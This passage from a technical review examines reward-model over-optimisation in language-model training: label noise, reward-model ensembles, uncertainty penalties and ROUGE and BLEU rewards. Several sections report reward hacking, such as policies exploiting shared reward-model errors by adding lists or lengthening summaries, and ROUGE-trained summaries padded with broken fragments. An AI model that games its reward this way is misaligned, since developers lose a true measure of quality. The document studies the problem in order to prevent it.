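The proof is too loose to give a useful value for that constant. If β = σ, its main bound on the quality lost to noise stays above σ until the round robin includes about 10³⁵ responses. The real loss is probably much smaller, since with 141 responses chance typically moves a response's share of wins by only two to four percentage points. The theorem therefore describes how the gain grows with more data, but it doesn't give a useful estimate of the quality lost to noisy labels in a data set of ordinary size.

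The theory also rests on strong assumptions. The most important for label noise is that raters' errors are independent given the quality of the responses. If all raters favour long answers, every comparison involving a long response is biased the same way, and more comparisons only make the wrong ranking more certain. The ceiling still holds, but the policy may never get near it.

The ceiling itself depends on the qualities of different responses being independent, so that comparing two responses gives no information about any others. Real reward models are useful because they generalise. If good answers share a recognisable feature, a few comparisons can improve the scores of many responses that no rater has seen. In the model, only p represents this overlap between prompts, and only crudely. Real scores are also not exactly normal. Aouad and colleagues plotted gold scores for four test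 prompts, and all four distributions had a longer tail on the low side.

The model also leaves out the errors that make true quality decline when the proxy is over-optimised. Its proxy score is the best possible estimate of quality given the labels and already includes the Bayesian discount for regressional error, so optimising it too far brings no further gain but does no harm on average. The formula therefore gives only the point at which the labels support no further gain.

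### A test with a third of the labels wrong

Using the 70-billion-parameter gold model, Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000 by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each prompt. For each proxy, they found the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. They fitted the curve a + b√(log M) to the results of ten proxies of the same size. For the smallest proxy, with 0.6 billion parameters and perfect labels, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for growth in proportion to √M and 57.1% for growth in proportion to M.

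In the noisy runs, each label was drawn at random, with probabilities set by the Bradley–Terry formula from the difference between the two gold scores. This reversed 33.6% of the labels. Each label was drawn only once, so the same errors remained throughout training. The curve still explained 95% to 96% of the variation for proxies of 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters. The noisy runs did not include the 4-billion-parameter proxy.

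This is good evidence that returns diminish steeply, but weaker evidence for the square root. A curve in plain log M fitted the noisy results about as well, and slightly better for the smaller proxy. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, the two curves have almost the same shape. A close fit also does not show how much the noise reduced quality, because a uniform loss would lower b without worsening the fit.

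The formula's absolute values should not be taken literally either. The experiments stopped at n = 8,192, or about 8 nats. At that point, with p = 1, drift would have been a tighter limit than data from about 1,500 comparisons onwards, but gold scores kept rising with more data well beyond that. The formula fits this only if p is about 0.005 or less.

### Combining several reward models

A developer who cannot get better labels can train several reward models, called an ensemble, and combine their scores. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al.) tested ensembles in a version of Gao's design, once without label noise and once with 25% of the labels reversed.

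Coste and colleagues chose 25% to match the rate at which human raters disagree, but that differs from the rate at which each rater is wrong. If two raters each make independent mistakes 25% of the time, they agree on 62.5% of comparisons, near the bottom of the usual range. If they disagree 25% of the time, each is wrong only about 15% of the time. The 25% of reversed labels may also do more damage than the 33.6% in the later experiment, because the later experiment's Bradley–Terry errors fall mostly on close pairs, while Coste and colleagues did not confine their reversals to such pairs.

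Coste and colleagues used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with between 7 million and 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, trained from the same pre-trained network on the same labels. They differed only in random seed, which changed the initial values of the scoring layer and the order of the training data. Coste and colleagues combined the five scores by taking the mean, by taking the lowest, or by subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean. The invented example below shows how the choice of method matters.

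| Response | Scores from five reward models | Mean | Lowest | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, which all score correctly | 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.00 |
| B, which one overrates | 0.5, 0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 4.0 | 1.20 | 0.4 | 0.22 |
| C, which all overrate | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

The mean ranks B above A because of a single bad score. The two conservative rules rank A above B, but all three rules rank C first.

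In best-of-n sampling with 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles beat the average single proxy by about 30% with perfect labels and by up to 70–75% with noisy ones. These figures compare gold scores at n = 12,500, by which point over-optimisation had lowered the single proxies' gold scores, so part of the improvement comes from avoiding that decline. Neither conservative rule showed any over-optimisation, but taking the ensemble's mean did when labels were noisy.

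Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO, where the conservative rules reduced it but did not eliminate it without a KL penalty. Adding a small penalty, with a weight of 0.01, eliminated it without noticeably reducing quality. A single proxy needed a weight of 0.2, which reduced quality significantly.

The disagreement between the five proxies helps explain why the conservative rules worked. With noisy labels, the variance of their scores grew about 2.5 times when PPO optimised the mean, but only about 20% when it optimised the mean minus a multiple of the variance. Optimising the mean had pushed the policy towards responses like B. All five proxies had learned from the same wrong labels, so the labels alone cannot explain the disagreement. Each proxy probably fitted the noise in its own way, and the ensemble could remove only the part of the error that differed between proxies.

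*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose a developer trains n reward models independently by the same procedure, averages their scores, and finds the best policy for that average under a KL penalty. As n grows, the policy's true quality approaches that of the best policy for the average of all the reward models the procedure could produce, with the gap shrinking in proportion to 1/√n. If that overall average is biased, training more reward models does not remove the bias's effect on the policy.

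If reward models' errors are independent and have equal variance, averaging four models reduces the error variance to a quarter of a single model's, and averaging five reduces it to a fifth. This is consistent with Coste and colleagues' finding that increasing an ensemble from three members to four clearly improved results, but adding a fifth usually helped little.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues also show why a weak penalty magnifies a scoring error. Under a penalty of weight λ, the best policy weights each response by e^(r/λ), where r is the response's reward, as in the derivation of DPO. Overrating a response by 1 therefore multiplies its odds relative to a correctly scored response by 2.7 when λ = 1, and by 148 when λ = 0.2.

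### Errors that every member shares

In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues looked for such shared errors in reward models for three tasks: dialogue, summaries of Reddit posts, and summaries that had to be consistent with a news article. Human raters had supplied the preferences for the first two. The team pre-trained five copies of T5, a Google language model, from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each copy five times, producing 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members were pre-trained separately with ensembles like those of Coste and colleagues, whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

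The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but they differed under optimisation. When used to choose one of 16 responses on dialogue and Reddit summaries, two models from different pre-training runs made different choices more than half the time. Models from the same pre-training run agreed more often, and they tended to give each other's choices scores that were too high.

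Ensembles of reward models worked better when their members were pre-trained separately. For best-of-n on the Reddit summaries, the policy beat the starting policy 90% of the time with separately pre-trained members, 87.3% with members that differed only in fine-tuning, and 85.3% with a single reward model. The judge was a larger T5 reward model that had learned from the same preference data, so it could share the smaller models' errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues judged policies after reinforcement learning with PaLM 2, which had not learned from that data, they saw more over-optimisation.

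Even in the most varied ensembles, the members had errors in common. About half of the policy's answers contained lists after it was trained on the dialogue task. On the Reddit task, summaries doubled in length, and so did the longest sequence they shared with the original post. On the news task, where the reward was for factual consistency, summaries became shorter and dropped numbers. All the members rewarded these changes, so the policy exploited the ensemble just as it exploited a single model.

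Better labels might not have prevented this. Lists appeared in about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected dialogue answers, so there was no sign that raters favoured them. Raters slightly favoured longer summaries, and training exaggerated that preference far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles capture uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that far from the training data their members can all extrapolate in the same wrong way.

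The two studies therefore disagree about how far ensembles solve the problem, perhaps partly because they defined true quality differently. In the experiments by Coste and colleagues, a gold reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so outputs that exploited a weakness it shared with the proxies were scored as good. Their results are convincing on random differences between proxies, but their design cannot detect a preference for lists if the gold model has it too.

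Ensembles are also expensive, because every member must score each rollout. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from a single reward model instead. They take e, the list of numbers in the model's last layer for a response, and compute

U = b√(eᵀS⁻¹e)

where S summarises the same numbers for all the responses in the preference data, and b sets the scale. U is small if the data contain many similar responses. In one dimension, with N training responses of the same size as e = 1, it is about b/√N. Such a measure could in principle flag a shift towards lists on which five reward models agree, because it depends on distance from the data rather than disagreement. The theorem behind it assumes an infinitely wide network, however.

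Zhang and colleagues also argue that penalising each response for its own uncertainty is too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst about every response at once, even if no single reward model could be wrong in all those ways. Their method looks for the single worst set of scoring weights within a plausible range and trains the policy against those weights. In human-assisted evaluations on dialogue and summarisation, it did better than standard PPO and earlier uncertainty-based methods.

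### Restraining extreme scores

Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, change how the reward model itself is trained. The Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the gap between the preferred and rejected scores widens, so training keeps widening the gap even after the order is right. They found that the scoring layer's weights kept almost the same overall size while the internal states it takes as input spread out. They blame this spread for the model scoring unfamiliar responses poorly.

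Their remedy adds a penalty equal to a fixed weight times the square of each training batch's average score. Eisenstein and colleagues had used a similar penalty on each pair of responses, but did so to give the members of an ensemble a common zero point.

The explanation for why the penalty works is incomplete. Hong and colleagues derive a correction proportional to each individual score, but the penalty as defined depends only on the batch average, so a batch with scores of +10 and −10 would incur no penalty. Even so, the internal states spread less with the penalty in their experiments.

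With reward models of 8 billion parameters, the method improved accuracy on difficult comparisons by more than 5%. Hong and colleagues then used the reward model to train a policy, which produced answers 40% shorter and had a 7% higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, an automatic test of chat responses. The policy's performance matters more than the reward model's accuracy, because Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) report in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that existing reward-model benchmarks correlate only weakly with the quality of the resulting policies. Hong and colleagues tested the method on unfamiliar prompts and responses, so neither of their results measures resistance to wrong labels.

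### Correcting labels with a few clean ones

*CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses wrong labels on single responses, such as a like or a dislike, rather than on comparisons. Its method lets the error rate vary, because raters seldom disagree about a response that ignores an explicit instruction but often disagree about whether practical help is better than sympathy.

Let μ now stand for the chance that a good response gets a "bad" label, and ν for the chance that a bad one gets a "good" label. When the observed label is "good", CleanRM replaces the usual loss with

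[(1 − ν) × loss(good) − μ × loss(bad)] / (1 − μ − ν)

and it uses the mirror image when the label is "bad". If both error rates are 0.2, a "good" label contributes 1.33 × loss(good) − 0.33 × loss(bad). A truly good response gets that label 80% of the time and the opposite label 20% of the time. Averaged over the two, the loss(bad) terms cancel and exactly one loss(good) remains. The correction becomes unstable as labels approach coin tosses. With error rates of 0.4, the two multipliers are 3 and −2, so each label has a large and often misleading effect.

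The error rates are unknown and generally cannot be estimated from noisy labels alone. Pan and colleagues therefore set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels. A small network estimates both error rates for each response and is trained to make the corrected labels resemble the clean labels of similar responses.

CleanRM was tested on three data sets, with labels reversed at rates that varied between responses. Accuracy was measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always predicting the average. Compared with no correction, CleanRM raised R² from −0.19 to 0.34 on HelpSteer, from 0.38 to 0.48 on UltraFeedback and from 0.65 to 0.80 on PKU-SafeRLHF. The best competing method, which also used the clean labels, reached 0.29, 0.47 and 0.77, so most of the improvement did not depend on CleanRM's particular technique. Estimating a single error rate for all responses gave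 an R² of only 0.10 on HelpSteer. CleanRM's average absolute error on HelpSteer was 0.163, worse than the 0.076 of one competing method.

The better reward models also produced safer policies. After GRPO training, Qwen3-8B scored 0.67 for safety on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, with the uncorrected reward model, 0.75 with the best competing method and 0.79 with CleanRM. All of these tests used simulated noise and clean labels that were correct by construction. In practice, the clean labels would come from experts or repeated ratings, and any bias in them would pass into the corrected reward model.

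## Rewarding overlap with a reference: summaries and chat answers

Reward models need preference labels, and clean labels are expensive. Scoring an output by the words it shares with a reference text doesn't require any preference labels. Researchers who trained summarisation models this way in 2017 got summaries that scored well but were badly written. In 2025, another group trained chat models this way and got results close to those from a reward model.

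### Training on ROUGE alone

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained a small recurrent neural network to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. It first learned to predict the next word of the reference summaries. They then switched to reinforcement learning, with ROUGE-L as the reward. For each article the network wrote one summary by sampling words and another by always taking the most probable word, and the second provided the baseline:

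advantage = ROUGE-L(sampled summary) − ROUGE-L(most probable summary)

ROUGE-L looks for the longest series of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. If the series has m words, the output c words and the reference r words, the score in its simplest form is

F = 2m/(c + r)

The table also includes ROUGE-1, which counts single shared words in any order. Five people rated each summary, and the ratings are averages over 100 articles.

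| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Readability (out of 10) | Relevance (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word | 38.30 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| ROUGE-L reward alone | 41.16 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

Training on ROUGE-L alone gave the highest scores on both measures but the worst summaries, which is over-optimisation by Wahi's test. The most common fault was a run of broken sentences at the end. One summary of a report on the Bahrain Grand Prix included "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It also credited Jenson Button with a qualifying record that belonged to Hamilton. This summary scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, while the next-word model's summary of the same article scored 41.6.

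The formula shows why such fragments can raise the score. An extra word adds 1 to c, and it adds 1 to m if it matches, so the expected score rises whenever the chance of a match is greater than m/(c + r), which is half the current score. At a ROUGE-L of 0.39, adding a word raises the expected score if the word has more than about a one-in-five chance of matching, even if it leaves a sentence unfinished. Names from the article and common words such as "in" and "and" could often have a chance that high.

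The combined objective in the last row added the next-word loss to the ROUGE reward. It kept about two-fifths of the gain in ROUGE-L and produced the most readable summaries of the three. The extra term works rather like a KL penalty, because it holds the network close to text that people wrote. But it did not make the summaries accurate. In the same example, the combined model's summary wrongly described Button as a team-mate of another driver.

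Paulus and colleagues also tried rewarding ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of words. The summaries then almost always ran to the maximum length and often stopped abruptly.

### ROUGE compared with a reward model

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) compared ROUGE directly with learned reward models. Their policies were much larger, GPT-3-style language models, and the main task was summarising Reddit posts. They used best-of-n, picking the summary with the highest ROUGE score against the reference in one set of runs and the highest reward-model score in the others. Human labellers then compared the chosen summaries with the references.

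Quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level under ROUGE than under any of the reward models. ROUGE was less reliable at picking out the better summaries. Broken sentences are unlikely to explain the gap this time, because every candidate came from the unchanged policy, which could already write fluently.

ROUGE also became less reliable as the summaries improved. When labellers compared two summaries from a model that had only learned to imitate references, ROUGE matched their choice about 57% of the time. For summaries from a model trained on human feedback, the match rate fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while the reward models matched 62% of the time. But under strong PPO training, an early reward model ended up giving higher scores to summaries that labellers liked less.

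### How people rated the references

The references were part of the problem. For the Reddit posts, they were short summaries written by the people who had posted them. When Stiennon and colleagues asked labellers to rate summaries from 1 to 7, only 23% of the references got a 7, compared with 45% of the summaries from the 6.7-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback. Labellers preferred that policy's summaries to the references in about 65% of comparisons, even after adjusting for length.

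The CNN and Daily Mail references, the kind Paulus and colleagues had used, did worse still. They averaged 5.54 out of 7, while the first three sentences of the article averaged 6.23. The three sentences were about 50% longer and so covered more. Adjusted for length, they would have scored about 5.68, still slightly above the references.

Stiennon and colleagues checked 143 of these comparisons and found 20 where labellers had rated the opening sentences at least three points above the reference. In 13 of the 20, the reference left out a key point. The references came from "highlights" on the news sites, which were often written for readers who had seen the headline, and the data set did not include headlines. In 10 of the 20, the reference contained information that was not in the article. Both faults are accuracy noise and are fixed errors.

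References of this quality limit how much a policy can improve by optimising ROUGE. A policy that reproduced every reference word for word would get a perfect score, but labellers would still prefer the article's first three sentences. Once a policy writes better summaries than its references, moving closer to their wording can make its output worse. That would also explain why ROUGE's agreement with labellers fell to chance for the stronger model, though Stiennon and colleagues did not test this.

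### How BLEU works

BLEU counts shared sequences of one, two, three and four words:

BLEU = BP × exp(w₁ log p₁ + w₂ log p₂ + w₃ log p₃ + w₄ log p₄)

Here p₁ is the share of the output's single words that match, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on. The weights w are normally ¼ each, which makes the second factor the geometric mean of the four shares. A word or sequence counts at most as often as it occurs in a reference, so repeating "the" does not help. The brevity penalty, BP, is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and exp(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r and c are the lengths of the reference and the output.

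Suppose that the reference is "The bridge opened in 1932".

| Response | One word | Two words | Three words | Four words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The bridge opened in 1923" (false) | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "It was opened to traffic in 1932" (true) | 3/7 | 1/6 | 0/5 | 0/4 |

The false response scores 0.67. The true one scores zero, because a single zero share makes the geometric mean zero. Practical versions avoid this by "smoothing" the counts, for example by adding 1 to the top and bottom of every fraction. The false response then scores 0.76 and the true one 0.26.

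BLEU can also use several references, giving credit for a match with any of them and taking r from the one closest in length to the output. Adding "The bridge was opened to traffic in 1932" as a second reference raises the true response's score from 0.26 to 0.73, but the false response still scores higher, at 0.76. More references reduce the noise from differences in style, but a response with a wrong date still loses credit only for the few sequences that contain it.

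### Agreement with chat users

Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found in *BLEUBERI* that BLEU did surprisingly well despite this weakness. They took 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. They had nine language models write references for each prompt, computed BLEU for both answers, and checked how often the user had chosen the higher-scoring one.

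| Method of choosing | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference from Qwen2.5-0.5B | 60.9% |
| The longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference from Claude 3.7 Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |

Chang and colleagues also tested a reward model with 27 billion parameters, but their paper gives its agreement as 75.6% in the introduction and 77.6% in the results, without explaining the difference. Both numbers remain in the version they revised for a conference in October 2025. The 8-billion-parameter model is the safer comparison, and they later used it for training.

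The strength of the model that wrote the reference clearly mattered. When a half-billion-parameter model wrote it, BLEU did worse than choosing the longer answer. The benefit of using several references is less certain. The set of two came from Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude's reference was not added until the set of four, so the sets differed in quality as well as size. Five references beat the best single reference by at most about two points, and with 889 prompts each percentage has a standard error of about 1.5 points.

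Across the reference models, agreement also fell as the gap in length between references and answers grew, with a correlation of −0.78. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers they were compared with, and Claude's were 1.6 times as long. Chang and colleagues suggest that long texts contain so many unmatched sequences that they obscure the useful differences.

The brevity penalty may be another reason. If two answers of 100 and 110 words match the reference equally well, the penalty makes the longer answer's score 16% higher when the reference has 160 words and 51% higher when it has 450. A very long reference therefore pushes BLEU towards choosing the longer answer, and that choice agrees with users only 65.1% of the time.

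BLEU agreed with people much more often than ROUGE had in 2020, largely because the comparisons were easier. The choice of metric explains little, since ROUGE-L did about as well as BLEU on the Chatbot Arena data. Chatbot Arena pairs answers from different models, and one may be off topic, in the wrong language or in the wrong format, all of which affect overlap. Stiennon and colleagues had compared summaries from similar or identical models, so the differences were smaller. Similarly, GRPO compares rollouts from a single policy, so the 74.2% agreement probably overstates how well BLEU ranks responses during training.

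On a larger set of about 18,000 comparisons, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code. It did poorly on mathematics and reasoning, where equivalent answers can look quite different.

### Training chat models on BLEU

Chang and colleagues then used BLEU as the reward in GRPO. They drew 50,000 prompts, many of them writing tasks, from Tulu 3, a public collection of instructions with reference answers. People wrote 45% of these answers, and language models wrote the rest. The team kept the 5,000 prompts on which the starting policy's output had the lowest BLEU score and trained on them for one pass, with eight rollouts per prompt.

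For comparison, they trained the same starting policies with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random rewards, and by plain imitation of the references. The table gives the average score on four sets of chat prompts, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | not tested |
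| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Imitation, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| Imitation, same number of steps as GRPO | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |

The random reward is an important control because random rewards have improved some Qwen models in mathematics. Here it hardly changed the larger Qwen model and made the smaller one worse, so BLEU must have carried real information. BLEU achieved about 90% of the reward model's gain on the larger Qwen model but only about 60% on the smaller one, which falls short of Chang and colleagues' claim that the two are "on par". On Llama, BLEU did slightly better than the reward model.

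In the last row, plain imitation of the same references, given as many training steps as GRPO, did better than BLEU on both Qwen models and about equally well on Llama. Most of the improvement may therefore come from the references, with BLEU as one of several ways to learn from them. Chang and colleagues point out that no comparison between the two methods is strictly fair, because a GRPO step and an imitation step do different things.

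The policies trained on BLEU showed none of the collapse seen in 2017. After BLEU training, the larger Qwen model's outputs averaged 686 tokens, compared with 554 after training on the reward model, and were only slightly more repetitive. On creative writing tasks, the BLEU-trained version scored 66.7 and the reward-model version 67.2. However, after BLEU training the smaller Qwen model began 51.6% of its answers with "Certainly!", a phrase found in under 1% of the references. Matching the references cannot explain this, and training on the reward model produced a similar pattern with "Sure!". Chang and colleagues suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in Qwen.

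They also tested factual accuracy with VeriScore, which automatically splits an answer into separate claims and checks each against web search results. Its score combines the share of claims that the search supports with the number of supported claims. Training on BLEU gave the best results on two sets of questions that need long answers. It scored 89.0 on one and 54.2 on the other, against 87.0 and 50.5 for training on the reward model. On a third set, of mostly short questions, the two training methods were level.

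These results suggest that rewarding overlap did not teach the policy to give up factual accuracy to match the references' wording, at least with mostly sound references. But VeriScore is a noisy measure. In one of the paper's examples, it accepted the claim that a Japanese woman lived through the Great Depression, then rejected almost the same claim a few lines later. It also does not check whether an answer addresses the question.

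### The human evaluation

All four chat benchmarks used a language model as the judge. Such a judge might favour answers that resemble text from other language models, which wrote over half of the reference pool. Human ratings can help check for this, but Chang and colleagues collected few. Two of the paper's authors, neither of whom had helped to set up the task, compared 120 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer from the larger Qwen model trained on BLEU and one from the same model trained on the reward model, and the raters didn't know which was which.

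One annotator judged the BLEU answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%. These figures count ties in BLEU's favour, so 50% would not mean equal quality. The second annotator preferred the reward model's answer in 57 of the 120 pairs, so if more than six of the other pairs were ties, BLEU lost more often than it won with this annotator. In the 63 pairs where both annotators had a clear preference, their agreement was only fair (Cohen's kappa of 0.34, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The ratings make a large loss of quality unlikely, but they are too few to show that the two methods are equal.

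### References from different models

If better references produce better policies, a developer could choose a source of references by checking how closely BLEU scores computed with them match human judgments. Chang and colleagues tested this in an appendix by training the larger Qwen model on the 1,000 hardest prompts, each time with references from a different source.

| Source of the references | Average benchmark score |
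|---|---|
| Tulu 3 (human and model answers) | 45.3 |
| Five references: Tulu 3 and four models | 44.2 |
| o4-mini | 42.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 42.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 41.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.6 |
| No reference (reward model) | 44.1 |

Across the five individual models, the correlation between agreement with users and the trained policy's score was 0.34. Chang and colleagues call this "moderately strong", but if the two measures were unrelated, a sample of five would still produce a correlation at least that far from zero more than half the time. So the result neither confirms nor rules out a useful link.

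The policy trained on references from Llama, a much smaller model, scored almost as high as the one trained on Claude's and slightly higher than the one trained on DeepSeek's. Training on the single Tulu 3 reference also worked better than training on the set of five that included it, so adding references from strong models did not help here. Chang and colleagues did not train on references from the half-billion-parameter model that had done badly in the agreement test, so the effect of very weak references on training is unknown.

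Gemini ranked highest on Chatbot Arena among the models that wrote references for this experiment, yet training on its references raised the policy's score only from 34.3 to 34.6. Length is the likely cause. Gemini's references averaged about 670 tokens, while the policy could write at most 512 during training. Even a 512-token response would get a brevity penalty of about 0.73 against a reference of average length, and a 256-token response would get about 0.20. The policy would therefore have had a strong incentive to write as much as it could, whatever the question. The paper does not test this by shortening the references, but if this explanation is right, Gemini's answers could be excellent and still make poor references, which would be an example of style noise.

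Agreement with people also did not predict results when Chang and colleagues changed the scorer. They put BLEU and the reward model's score on the same scale and averaged them, and the average agreed with users more often than either did alone. But training on the average gave 43.9, slightly below BLEU (45.3) and the reward model (44.1) on the same number of prompts. These are small differences between single experiments, so they show only that higher agreement brought no visible gain.

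### Why the outcomes differed

Chang and colleagues credit their success to a combination of stronger starting models, better references and better training algorithms. They did not test these factors by reproducing the earlier failures and changing one factor at a time. The older studies also differ from theirs in almost every respect, so the evidence for each explanation is partial.

The evidence for better references as the explanation is fairly good. In the summarisation studies, the references were often worse than what a policy could write or copy. In the chat study, many came from models much stronger than the policy, so the policy could improve by imitating them. When the agreement test changed only the source of the reference, keeping the metric and the answers the same, agreement rose from 60.9% to over 72%. The training test supports the explanation less clearly, because a small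 Llama model's references worked nearly as well as Claude's. Neither test put false statements into otherwise good references, so the separate effect of accuracy noise is still unmeasured.

Stronger starting models are a plausible part of the answer. The 2017 network had learned to write only from news summaries, so its fluency was easy to destroy. Modern language models have learned from far more text, so a short run of reinforcement learning is less likely to destroy theirs. Chang and colleagues also had to train Llama on ordinary instructions before GRPO, because it was too weak to start with GRPO directly. But none of these studies isolated the effect by running the same reward and references on a weak and a strong model. Fluency alone is also not enough, since Stiennon and colleagues' policies could already write well and optimising ROUGE still gave poor results.

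The amount of optimisation probably matters too. The most direct evidence is from 2017, when Paulus and colleagues kept the network, articles and references the same and raised readability from 4.18 to 7.04 by balancing the ROUGE reward with the next-word loss. This was enough to prevent collapse even with bad references and a weak model. But it also changed the objective, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of optimisation strength.

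The chat study reports only final results, with no curve of quality against BLEU during training. Two of its results suggest that BLEU's useful range may be limited. Training the larger Qwen model on 5,000 prompts instead of 1,000 lowered its score from 45.3 to 44.6 with BLEU as the reward, but raised it from 44.1 to 45.9 with the reward model. The changes are small, and the larger set also included easier prompts.

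The difficulty of the prompts had a much bigger effect. With 1,000 prompts in each run, BLEU training gave 45.3 on the hardest prompts, 40.7 on a random selection and 33.4 on the easiest, which was slightly below the starting policy's score. The policy's responses to easy prompts already overlap heavily with the reference, so the remaining differences in score may reflect mostly word choice, and GRPO magnifies them. Easy prompts may also need simpler or shorter answers than the benchmarks do, which would produce the same result. If wording is the cause, a long run on hard prompts should eventually have the same problem, as more of them become easy.

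The choice of metric may have contributed too. BLEU's four-word sequences reward short stretches of normal writing, whereas ROUGE-L allows gaps, so broken sentences can still score well. With five references, Chang and colleagues' combined BLEU and ROUGE-L reward scored 41.6, compared with 44.2 for BLEU alone, a modest drop that was far smaller than the collapse of 2017.

BLEU may not be the best way to use a good reference, either. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) introduced PrefBERT, a learned metric for long answers, and used it as the reward in GRPO. Human raters preferred the resulting policies to those trained with traditional metrics such as ROUGE-L.

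## Errors and style in human reference translations

The summarisation and chat studies could not separate the effect of a reference's accuracy from that of its style. Research on machine translation comes closer, because the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects human ratings every year of many systems' translations of the same texts. Researchers can keep the translations and the metric fixed, change only the reference, and see how well the metric's scores agree with the human ratings.

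### Translationese

Human translators tend to keep the word order of the source, choose words close to it, and simplify. Linguists call the result translationese. It can be accurate, but it is a form of style noise, because a system that translates phrase by phrase will share more wording with such a reference than a system that writes natural prose.

Freitag, Grangier and Caswell (2020), in *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent*, measured the effect on 1,997 English news sentences translated into German. They commissioned a second translation to go with the official one, then asked other linguists to paraphrase both "as much as possible". Milder instructions had changed very little in a trial. One headline read "The Bells of St. Martin's Fall Silent as Churches in Harlem Struggle". The official German translation follows the English order, while one paraphrase says, roughly,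 that the problems in Harlem's churches are silencing the bells of St. Martin.

Freitag and colleagues ranked 22 systems by their BLEU scores against each reference and compared each ranking with the human ranking. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs of systems that are in the same order in both rankings minus the share that are in opposite orders.

| Reference | Human rating of its accuracy (out of 100) | Agreement of BLEU with the human ranking (τ) |
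|---|---|---|
| Official translation | 85.3 | 0.72 |
| Second translation | 86.7 | 0.76 |
| Paraphrase of the official translation | 81.8 | 0.79 |
| Paraphrase of the second translation | 80.8 | 0.77 |

The rise in τ from 0.72 to 0.79 corrects the order of about 8 of the 231 pairs of systems. The improvement was larger among the best systems, which are the hardest to tell apart. The system that people rated highest ranked sixth of the top seven when scored against the official reference, and first when scored against its paraphrase. On the previous year's test set, paraphrasing raised τ from 0.75 to 0.91.

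Using the paraphrases as references gave better system rankings, although raters found them less accurate, so style mattered more than accuracy at this level of quality. Freitag and colleagues suspect that raters find literal translations easier to check, so the true difference in accuracy may be smaller than the ratings suggest.

BLEU scores for the top systems fell from around 44 with standard references to around 14 with paraphrased ones, but the remaining matches were more informative. With standard references, the best system's most frequent four-token match was the German for ", he said.", which occurred 28 times. With paraphrased references, the most frequent matches were specific details such as "Wheeling, West Virginia".

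Adding references did not remove the bias. BLEU reached 0.75 with the two standard translations and also with all four references. The standard translations share a literal style, and the paraphrases add few matches that the standard ones lack.

A comparison of three German systems shows how this bias can give better systems lower scores. People gave 84.5 to a plain system, 86.1 to one with an added step that makes the output more natural, and 87.8 to one that had also learned from extra German text. BLEU against the official reference gave them 39.4, 34.6 and 37.9, ranking the plain system first. BLEU against the paraphrased reference gave them 12.5, 12.7 and 12.9, which matches the human ranking but with very small gaps. Developers who relied on the official reference would have rejected both improvements, and a policy trained on BLEU against it would probably learn to translate more literally.

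### Better references and more of them

*Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (Zouhar and Bojar, 2024) compares four English–Czech references of increasing quality. The first two came from standard translation agencies, the third from a high-quality agency, and the fourth from translation scholars who aimed for the best possible version. Zouhar and Bojar took pairs of translations of the same sentence whose human scores differed by at least 25 points, and checked whether six metrics ranked the better one higher.

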